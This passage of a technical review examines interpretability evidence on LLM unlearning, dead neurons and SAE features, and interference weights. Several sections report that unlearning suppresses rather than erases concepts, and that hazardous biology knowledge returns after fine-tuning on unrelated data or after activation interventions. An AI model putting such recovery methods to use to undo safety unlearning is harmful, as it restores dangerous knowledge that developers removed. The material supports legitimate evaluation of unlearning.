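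One such vector belongs to neuron 10,513 in layer 20 of Llama. Its top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm", "Ministry" and "wand". Several are pieces of longer words, such as "Hog" from "Hogwarts" and "Herm" from "Hermione". These tokens, which come from the weights alone, strongly suggest that the vector has something to do with Harry Potter.

The average-logit filter is a strange choice, because a vector that raised every logit by the same amount would have a high average but leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The search also covers only the tokens at the top of each vector's list, so it would miss a concept that a gated neuron promotes through negative activations. These problems don't count against the vectors that the search found, but they mean the benchmark is not a complete list of concept-related neurons.

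### The causal test

Next, the researchers checked whether each write vector affects what the model writes about its concept. GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions per concept, such as who Harry Potter's two best friends are, and the researchers recorded the model's normal answers. They then added random noise to only that vector and asked the questions again, along with questions about five other concepts. They compared the new answers with the old ones using BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and equals 1 when two texts are identical. A vector passed if the BLEU score was more than 0.2 lower for answers about its own concept than for answers about the others.

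| | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors with a clear concept | 130 | 245 |
| Failed the causal test | 25 (19.2%) | 65 (26.5%) |
| Kept in the benchmark | 105 | 180 |

About a quarter of the vectors (90 of 375) failed, even though their weights were about as clearly interpretable as weights can be. The difference between the two models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Adding noise to a neuron's write vector has no effect unless the neuron fires. A vector could therefore fail because its neuron barely fired on the ten questions, because the neuron fired just as much on other topics, or because its contribution was too small to change the wording. The failure rate does not distinguish between these causes.

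Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, so its length was about 6.4. A Llama concept vector has a length of about 1.2, judging by how far similar noise turned these vectors in a later experiment. The test therefore replaces the vector with a mostly random one over five times as long. Whenever the neuron fires, it adds this random vector to the model's activations, which could spoil the answer even if the original vector had contributed nothing to it.

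A pass shows that the neuron fires more strongly on questions about its concept than on other questions. Together with the tokens, this is good evidence that the neuron is about Harry Potter, but it doesn't measure how much the model relied on the neuron. Setting the vector to zero would have tested that more directly.

The failure rate of 24% can't be applied to aligned neurons in general, because ConceptVectors started with the neurons and kept only those with an exceptionally clean topic. An auditor typically starts with a concept and ranks all neurons by cosine, as the toxicity studies did. Many neurons on such a list have mixed or meaningless top tokens, so the failure rate there is probably much higher, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

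The cut-off also means that a vector with a BLEU gap of 0.15 counts as a failure, although damaging it may well have had a real effect. The researchers tested only the vectors that passed the earlier steps, so the study gives no estimate of how many neurons matter for a concept without showing it in their tokens.

### What unlearning did to the vectors

Hong and colleagues then applied eight unlearning methods to the concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting text about the concept, and gradient difference adds a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. DPO trains the model to prefer a passage about another concept over its own original passage about the target concept. NPO (negative preference optimization) only makes the original passage less likely, and NPO+KL adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers ran NPO+KL once on all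 the weights and once on only the MLP write vectors.

The other two methods are versions of MEMIT, a technique that edits individual facts by changing the write vectors in four layers. One version replaces the object of each fact with a meaningless one, and the other makes the model's internal predictions of the answer as uncertain as possible.

For comparison, the researchers added a procedure called Needle, which adds noise to the concept vector and then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. Needle requires knowing the right vector in advance. The table gives the results for Llama. Token overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both the top-token list from before unlearning and the one from after, divided by the number that appear in either list. The last two columns are BLEU scores against the model's original answers.

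| Method | Cosine with the original vector | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO+KL | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| NPO+KL, write vectors only | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
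| MEMIT, meaningless object | 0.924 | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, maximum uncertainty | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The six fine-tuning methods left the concept vectors almost unchanged. The same was true in OLMo, with cosine similarities of 0.999 and token overlaps of 0.96 to 0.97. MEMIT changed the vectors more, as expected of a method that edits them directly, but most of the top tokens remained.

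Much of the forgetting suggested by the low scores is a general change in how the model answers. Answers about other concepts changed almost as much as answers about the target concept, and in OLMo, gradient difference changed them more (they scored 0.059, against 0.148 for the target concept). Some answers were still fluent, such as Llama's answer after gradient difference that Harry Potter attended "Watford Boarding School for Magical Children".

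Hong and colleagues also measured activations for ten of Llama's concepts. On ordinary questions about a concept, the activation of that concept's neuron averaged 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference and 1.42 after unlearning with DPO. The other neurons in the same layer averaged close to zero in all three cases. The researchers conclude that unlearning suppresses the concept vectors without erasing them.

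The vectors do remain, but the suppression is modest. After unlearning with gradient difference, the concept neurons still wrote 86% as much as before, while the model's answers had changed almost completely. Something else must have caused most of that change. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests one candidate, reporting that unlearning methods produce "spurious unlearning neurons" that hide the target knowledge by counteracting it.

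Adversarial prompts generally raised the concept neurons' activations again. But the prompts had a similar effect in the original model, so the increase isn't specific to undoing unlearning.

Needle changes only one vector, but it cut the BLEU score for answers about the target concept to 0.462 in Llama and 0.313 in OLMo. It also cut the score for other concepts to 0.534 and 0.447. The extra fine-tuning probably caused the drop for other concepts, since noise alone had barely affected them in the causal test. With other settings, on ten Llama concepts, Needle kept the score for other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8, and adversarial prompts recovered almost nothing about the target.

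The model's answers after Needle fit the idea that noise disrupts the model wherever the neuron fires. When asked about Harry Potter's school, Llama produced broken words and stray letters. A model that only lacked the fact would presumably have guessed. After Needle damaged the Amazon Alexa vector, the model still correctly described Alexa as Amazon's voice assistant, so one vector does not hold everything the model knows about a concept.

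### Restoring weights and restoring activations

A more direct way to locate the effect of unlearning is to put parts of the original model back. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this for ten concepts in each of the same two models, after unlearning with DPO or gradient difference. They restored one ingredient at a time, in five neighbouring layers at once, and scored the recovery as

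$$1 - \frac{\text{distance between restored and original logits}}{\text{distance between unlearned and original logits}},$$

where the distance is the mean squared difference. A score of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the original write vectors scored below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the original MLP activations in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring activations and attention outputs together reached a peak score above 0.9. So the unlearned model's write vectors still produce the old answers if they receive the old activations.

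Some of this recovery is due to the method, because the restored activations come from the original model and contain its knowledge of the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the unlearned model could produce such activations itself.

The near-zero score for write vectors is also weak evidence that changes to them have little effect. When NPO+KL trained only the write vectors, the answers changed a great deal, even though each concept vector moved by only about 1% of its length. The effect must therefore have come from small shifts in many write vectors, which together altered the activations in later layers, much as DPO's small changes added up in the toxicity experiments. Restoring five of the 32 layers could easily miss an effect spread so widely.

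### Scoring how much is left

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this kind of patching into a score. It requires the original model and a "retain" model that never saw the target data. At each layer, the researchers copy the unlearned model's residual stream into the original model at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure the drop $\Delta_u$ in the answer's log-probability. They do the same with the retain model, which gives a drop of $\Delta_r$. The score is equivalent to

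$$\frac{\sum \min(\max(\Delta_u, 0), \Delta_r)}{\sum \Delta_r},$$

summed over the layers where $\Delta_r$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's states are as unhelpful as those of a model that never had it.

In one example, a model was supposed to have unlearned the answer "historical fiction". Projecting its intermediate states onto the vocabulary suggested that the answer was mostly erased (0.801 on the same scale), but patching suggested much less erasure (0.209). Unlearning had shifted the representation so that the output matrix could no longer decode it, while the original model's later layers still could. This example was hand-picked, and vocabulary projection did nearly as well as patching at separating 30 models trained with the target data from 30 trained without it (0.927 against 0.971, where 0.5 is guessing).

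The best configurations of eight unlearning methods scored between 0.25 and 0.87, so some came fairly close to erasure. The methods targeted facts about invented authors that a model with about a billion parameters had learned through fine-tuning. Such facts may well be easier to remove than knowledge of Harry Potter. A method that wrecks the model's representations can also score 1, so a high score is weak evidence of erasure unless the model still works otherwise.

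Internal scores like this one seem to provide information that behavioural tests miss. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that models that show similar forgetting in their behaviour differ widely in how accessible the knowledge remains inside them. Among models unlearned with the same method, those in which the knowledge was more accessible recovered more of it when attacked.

### When restoring one number brings a feature back

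In a small network, researchers can know exactly what a feature contributes. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. They fixed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one axis, so that deleting B's direction would delete A too. They then trained the output weights to stop reconstructing B while leaving the encoder, which does the compressing, unchanged.

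The output for B goes through a ReLU. Suppose that B's presence adds 0.5 to the unit's input and that training has lowered the unit's bias to -0.6. The total is -0.1, so the output is zero and the unit looks dead. The remaining connection is visible in the weights but not in the activations. Restoring the bias to -0.1 raises the output to 0.4 when B is present and leaves it at zero when the input is empty. In all 100 networks of this kind, B still raised its own unit's input after suppression.

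Restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. AUROC is the chance that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. The recovery is partial, since a bias only moves the threshold and can't help where other features have pushed an input without B above one with it.

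The trick depends heavily on the set-up, as separate groups of 30 networks show.

| Network | AUROC before suppression | After suppression | After restoring the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoder, ReLU output | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| Extra trainable ReLU layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Encoder learned in pretraining, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |
| Fixed encoder, GELU output | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

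With GELU, the output for B became about 20 times smaller but still distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, so there was nothing for the bias to recover. In a behavioural test that measured only the size of the output, this would have looked like forgetting.

When suppression could also change the encoder, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501). B's encoder vector had shrunk from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe could barely detect B in the hidden layer. A more flexible classifier still detected it with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, but it failed once a little noise was added. So neither a failed repair nor a failed linear probe proves that a concept was deleted.

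The encoder vector shrank almost as much when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. B shares dimensions with the other features and disturbs their reconstruction, so shrinking B's encoder vector reduces their error. B is independent of the other features in these networks, whereas a real concept often helps predict related ones, which might protect it. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

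### Recovery through unrelated training

Further training on other material can have the opposite effect. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses. A clause holds when all of its input variables are true, and the network's single output should be on when at least one clause holds. The first-layer weights show directly which neurons encode which clause.

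The researchers removed a clause using gradient ascent, the task-vector method or distillation. Gradient ascent works as described above. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. After removing the clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network only on the other clauses. They counted the removed clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of its examples within 60 rounds.

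| Removal method | Cosine distance from original weights | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Recovered, clauses sharing variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | up to 0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | up to 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 0% | 6% |

If unlearning hardly moves the weights, the concept may still be in them, although distance alone doesn't predict how often a clause returns. Gradient ascent moved the weights least, yet the clauses it removed came back less often than those removed with task vectors. Slow recovery isn't a pure measure of erasure either. The distilled networks failed to relearn the clause from a mixture of all the clauses, including that one, but they always relearned it from examples of that clause alone.

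Kodama and colleagues find that fine-tuning moves the weights back along the same line that removal had moved them along. For most kinds of neuron and clause, over 90% of the change lay along that line, compared with the 30% to 40% expected from random changes. This supports their view that unrelated training reverses the removal. But the variables in a clause play identical roles, so their weights probably tend to rise and fall together, and this alone would put most changes near the same line.

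The 80% criterion also counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to switch its output on for any input would meet it too. *Hidden, Not Deleted* includes a check for this problem. Replacing B's suppressed output with its absolute value made the output much larger, but it was larger for inputs without B than for inputs with B, and the AUROC fell to 0.159.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can overstate recovery in language models for a similar reason. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally scores 73% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. One unlearned version scored 28%, and fine-tuning it on school mathematics raised this to almost 70%. Another version rose from 27% to 56% after an intervention on its activations, but it wrote incoherent text in response to every question.

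The same kind of intervention corrected answers in two more coherent versions, but the model's written reasoning supported the right choice in only 40% to 47% of the corrected answers sampled. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the choice or failed to support it. The figure was 60% to 63% for questions that these versions had answered correctly all along, so part of the shortfall comes from damage that unlearning had already done.

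## Neurons and features that never fire in large samples

The concept neurons in the unlearning experiments kept firing, though less strongly than before. Other neurons never fire in samples of millions of tokens. There are no activations to study for these neurons, so the only clues to what they might do are in their weights.

### Counting dead neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted the dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran these models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, forum posts, legal texts and medical abstracts, and called a neuron dead if it never fired.

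Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the networks. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, while the second half had practically none. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The model with 350 million parameters was an exception and had no dead neurons. Unlike the other models, it applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, so this seemingly minor design choice may have a large effect on the number of dead neurons.

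Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each respond to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, and rarely to anything else. If some neurons detect single words, others may detect words or phrases too rare to appear in 20 million tokens, as the researchers acknowledge. A neuron they counted as dead may be unable to fire, or it may respond to a pattern that wasn't in the sample.

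Later counts vary widely, partly because of the activation function. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that 23% of first-layer neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% in Phi-2, which uses the activation function GELU. The share was at most 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, which use SiLU. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that rarely give exact zeros, so for these models Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead if its value stayed between -0.1 and 0.1 on every input.

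This threshold is stricter for SiLU than for GELU, because GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero for any input below about -1.5, while SiLU's input has to fall below about -3.5. Some of the gap between Phi-2 and the other models may therefore come from the threshold. A neuron that always outputs -0.05 still has an effect, as the toxicity experiments showed with GPT-2's small negative activations.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter design with different activation functions. Each layer has 5,632 neurons. With SiLU, all of them had non-zero activations on a typical token. With ReLU, an average of 911 did, and adding a training penalty on large activations reduced that to 29.

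These figures are per token, so most of the inactive neurons may well fire on other tokens. But with the penalty, over 30% of neurons did not fire at all during a training step of about a million tokens. Stronger penalties raised this share.

Most of these neurons stopped firing very early in training, so they probably weren't detectors for rare patterns. The researchers also nearly eliminated dead neurons by partly replacing those neurons' incoming weights with random noise after every training step. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 46.6% with this change and 46.2% without it.

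In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) also trace dead neurons to training, in this case to Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into changes in the weights). With Muon, a neuron that receives a weak training signal can also receive small updates, so it may never catch up. They found about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288 in Rnj-1, a model trained with Muon, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer (28.6%) were dead.

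Over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were also dead on the others, which covered web text, code and mathematics. This is good evidence that few of them fire only on a different kind of ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that they have no rare triggers, because Dewulf and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if its training signal and its average activation size were both very low. A neuron that fires strongly on one token in 100,000 could probably meet both conditions. They call these results preliminary.

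### How the count changes with the sample

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) counted the silent neurons in one model, which had six layers of 32,768 neurons, over samples of three sizes. The table gives the share of neurons that stayed silent.

| | One token | Sequence of 512 tokens | Batch of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
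| First layer | 95.9% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| Last layer | 97.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |

In a single sequence, 42% of the neurons in the last layer never fired, but most of those fired somewhere in the larger batch. In the first layer, using 16 times as much text barely changed the number of silent neurons. It is therefore useful to know how this number changes as the sample grows. If it is still falling quickly, many of the silent neurons probably do fire, but rarely.

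The number of inputs matters in larger models too. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the BLOOMZ-7B neurons that were inactive at the last token of one factual prompt stayed inactive across the whole test set. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) recommends labelling a silent neuron "dead on" a named sample, and notes that a high share of such neurons may mean the sample is unrepresentative.

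Wild and Anderson also tested whether the model needed its silent neurons. Early in training, they found the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and fixed them at zero for the rest of the run. Accuracy did not differ statistically from a normal run, whereas fixing a random 30% at zero ruined the model. The silent neurons were evidently not needed for average performance, but average performance on ordinary text would hardly change if the model lost a neuron that matters on one token in a million.

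### What silence proves

Suppose a neuron fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and that whether it fires on one token is independent of the others. The chance that it stays silent for $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a neuron or feature fires on a small fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that it never fires in $n$ independent tokens is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3. So if it never fires in the sample, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

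| Silent tokens | Upper limit on the firing rate | Firings this allows in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 370 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 300,000 |
| 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 150,000 |

A neuron that never fires in a sample of ten million tokens could still fire up to 300,000 times in a trillion tokens of use, though the true number may be zero. Lowering that limit to one firing would require a sample of three trillion tokens in which the neuron never fires, which is three times the amount of use the test is meant to cover.

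The limit also applies only to a single neuron chosen in advance. If 100,000 neurons all fired at a rate of exactly $3/n$, about 5,000 of them would be silent in the sample by chance. Covering all 352,256 neurons of Llama-2-7B at once requires replacing the 3 with $\ln(352{,}256/0.05)$, which is about 15.8. Under this limit, any neuron that stays silent for ten million tokens could still fire up to 1.6 million times in a trillion tokens.

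The bound is weaker still for real text because, as Cetin and colleagues note, non-zero activations tend to be highly correlated within a sequence. Suppose the ten million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron fires 100 times in every document on some rare topic and never elsewhere. The sample then contains only 10,000 independent trials. If the neuron never fires in it, the share of documents on that topic is below 3 in 10,000, so the neuron could still fire up to 30 million times in a trillion tokens, 100 times the earlier limit.

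A large sample can also contain few of the text positions where a neuron fires. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions. Ten million tokens split into sequences of 2,048 include fewer than 5,000 first positions, so they test such a neuron much less thoroughly than they seem to.

The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. If a neuron responds to a language that the sample lacks, we can't use its firing rate in the sample to predict how often it will fire on text in that language. The assumption fails most clearly when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make the neuron fire. A larger sample of ordinary text can't fix this, but some proofs and estimates for rare behaviour don't require observing it.

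### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

If a component never fires, its weights still show what it would write if it did, and this may hint at what would make it fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how useful such hints are. They studied about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models, and had GPT-4o mini describe each one from three kinds of evidence:

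- **Activating inputs:** the sentences from a large dataset on which the feature is most active.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the 50 tokens that the feature's write direction promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most.
- **Amplification:** the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers hold the feature at a high value on 32 random snippets of text.

Vocabulary projection uses only weights, while the other two methods require running the model. Finding activating inputs for all the MLP features of Gemma-2-2B took over 100 times as much computation as vocabulary projection, even with a fairly small dataset.

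The researchers scored each description on how well it predicts inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

For the output test, the model continued three short prompts while the researchers held the feature at four values, two positive and two negative. They did the same with two random features, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives pass rates for three groups of features, with margins of error between one and three percentage points.

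| Features | Test | Activating inputs | Vocabulary projection | Amplification | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP SAE | Inputs | 56.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 62.7% |
| | Outputs | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream SAE | Inputs | 44.4% | 23.7% | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| | Outputs | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | Inputs | 39.7% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50.2% |
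| | Outputs | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 37.1% |

Activating inputs were clearly the best single guide to what makes a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the two output-based methods, vocabulary projection and amplification, were better at predicting outputs. The scores for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream features support this, with vocabulary projection at 56.5%, amplification at 54.9% and activating inputs at 49.2%. Elsewhere in the table, the advantage is small or absent. For GPT-2's residual stream, activating inputs scored highest, though by less than the margin of error.

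The input scores are hard to compare across types of component. Most SAE features are exactly zero on most text, so a feature with a poor description is usually zero on all ten test sentences and fails the test. Neurons in a gated model almost always have some non-zero activation, so a useless description would pass about half the time. This probably explains why vocabulary projection scored as high as 71.2% on the input test for neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 85.6% for activating inputs.

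Combining evidence from inputs and outputs improved most of the scores, which suggests that the two often provide different information. One feature, for example, was active on sentences about business and financial competition, and its output promoted the concept of war. Together these point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would have suggested alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also manually compared descriptions based on activating inputs with descriptions based on vocabulary projection, for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both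 tests, so clear mismatches are probably more common among all features.

### Waking dead features

The researchers then used output-side descriptions to look for inputs that activate dead features. They took 1,850 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, marked as dead. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions from vocabulary projection and amplification. The researchers also built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens these methods identified. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

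They revived 576 features, or 31%. Of these, 491 came from SAEs trained on the residual stream and 85 from SAEs trained on MLP layers. The paper gives the success rates as 62% and 9.1%, but if each type made up half the sample, the first rate would be 53%. The gap between the two types is large with either figure.

One success was a feature in layer 23. It promoted tokens related to games and players, and it fired on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about games. The weights had correctly suggested both what would activate the feature and what it would do.

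Most of the other successes are less convincing. Only 70 features fired on one of Gemini's sentences, while 423 fired on a prompt containing only a beginning-of-text marker and one token. Models often behave unusually at the start of a text. Cetin and colleagues found far more active neurons on the first few tokens than later, and Voita and colleagues report that a beginning-of-text marker accounts for most of the activations of many OPT neurons. Some of the features may therefore have fired because the prompt was so short, whatever the token was. Trying the same number of random tokens would have tested this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

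The original sample may also have barely covered these conditions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's standard sample as 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. By the $3/n$ rule, a feature that never fires in this sample could still fire about once per million tokens. Only 25,000 of the sampled tokens come at the start of a sequence, and Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so most of the vocabulary can't have appeared in that position.

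The experiment shows that "dead" was the wrong label for at least 576 of the 1,850 features, but not how often those features would fire in ordinary use. The other 1,274 may need inputs that nobody tried.

### Dead neurons and dead SAE features

A dead neuron can still change the model's output if some input makes it fire, because it writes to the residual stream. An SAE feature is part of a separate network that researchers train to describe the model, so it has no effect on what the model does unless they feed the SAE's output back into it. A fault in the SAE may also be the reason a feature never fires.

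Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a clear example. With identical settings, almost none of an SAE's features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The cause was a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations. Before training, when an SAE's biases are zero, a feature with read vector $w$ receives the input

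$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector and $\mu$ is its average. Only the second term depends on the particular input. If $\mu$ is large and $w$ points away from it, the first term is so negative that the feature can never fire.

Let $\gamma$ be the length of the average vector divided by the typical size of the variation around it. Simon and colleagues show that the share of features that a ReLU keeps silent on all of $N$ samples at the start of training is about

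$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15. With 100,000 samples, $C$ is 4.26 and the formula gives 39%. With ten million samples it still gives 36%, so collecting more data would hardly help. (The actual share was higher because these SAEs also keep only the most active features on each input, which silences many more.)

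Training can revive sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that never fire, but only very slowly when the activations have a large offset. For an SAE trained on AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation beforehand worked much better, cutting the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. AlphaFold3 hadn't changed, so the SAE had produced most of the dead features.

The training method can affect how many features are dead, meaning they never fire. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes an SAE with 9,216 features, trained on a Gemini model's numerical representations of medical texts. With 64 features active per text, 29.4% of the features were dead. Adding a training objective that makes dead features reconstruct what the other features miss reduced this to 0.4% on the same data. Without that objective, allowing 256 active features per text reduced it to 4.1%.

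Some SAE features that never fire in a sample are rare rather than dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over windows of ten to fifty million tokens, because counts from a single batch often include rare but meaningful features. The 1,274 features that never fired in Gemma's SAEs could be rare or dead. They are weak evidence about Gemma, since another SAE trained on the same activations might have far fewer dead features.

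## Large connections that do nothing in a one-layer transformer

A neuron or feature that never fires has no effect, however large its weights are. A connection between two components can also have no effect, even when both fire often, if they never fire on the same input or if the connection promotes an output that the rest of the model makes almost impossible. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for such connections first in artificial networks and then in a small language model, where they could measure what individual connections contribute.

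### Why sharing dimensions creates unwanted connections

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reuse the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. A matrix $W$ compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The product $U = W^\top W$ contains the virtual weight from every input feature to every output. The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so the ideal $U$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions, because the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

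For example, take the earlier pentagon of five features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others have a cosine of -0.81, so

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 \\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 \\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

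Only the five virtual weights equal to 1 are part of the task. Training can't remove any of the other 20 without moving a direction, which changes several more. In this example, every output has a bias of -0.31, and every feature that is present has a value of 1.

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
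| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, setting all 20 unwanted connections to zero would not change the outputs, although half of these connections are nearly as large as the wanted ones. When features 1 and 3 occur together, each pushes the other's output below zero, and both raise output 2. The network therefore misses both features that are present and indicates feature 2, which is absent. Removing the connection from feature 3 to output 1 would raise output 1 from 0 to 0.69, so this connection is harmful here. But when features 1 and 2 occur together, the connections between them raise both outputs from 0.69 to the correct value.

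Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its value in an ideal, uncompressed network. The second depends on whether removing the weight makes the loss (the network's prediction error) worse. All 20 unwanted weights in the pentagon are interference by the first definition, but applying the second requires knowing how often the features occur together.

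One network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, was trained twice from different random starting points. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the unwanted weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. In a harder design, 128 features shared 16 dimensions, and each output had to combine several features instead of copying one. The wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

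Another of their networks has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occur together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. This makes sense, because a negative connection between two features that never occur together costs nothing. It also means that some of the largest weights in a network may be ones it never uses. (Olah and colleagues describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.)

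Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the harder design and trained a ranking of its 16,384 virtual weights to give a low loss however many of the top-ranked weights are kept. With the right number kept, the pruned network had a lower loss than the full one. Removing weights one at a time can't show this, because two weights may cancel or reinforce each other. The replication differs from the original only in that the compressing matrix stayed fixed during training.

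### Expanding a small transformer into its connections

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a real but very small transformer that they trained on English text and computer code. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and about 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation step, so every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

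The researchers re-expressed the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features to get units with clearer meanings than neurons. They calculated a virtual weight for every pair of units that can interact directly. The input side has 5,120 units, one for each vocabulary token and one for each of the 1,024 positions in a text.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
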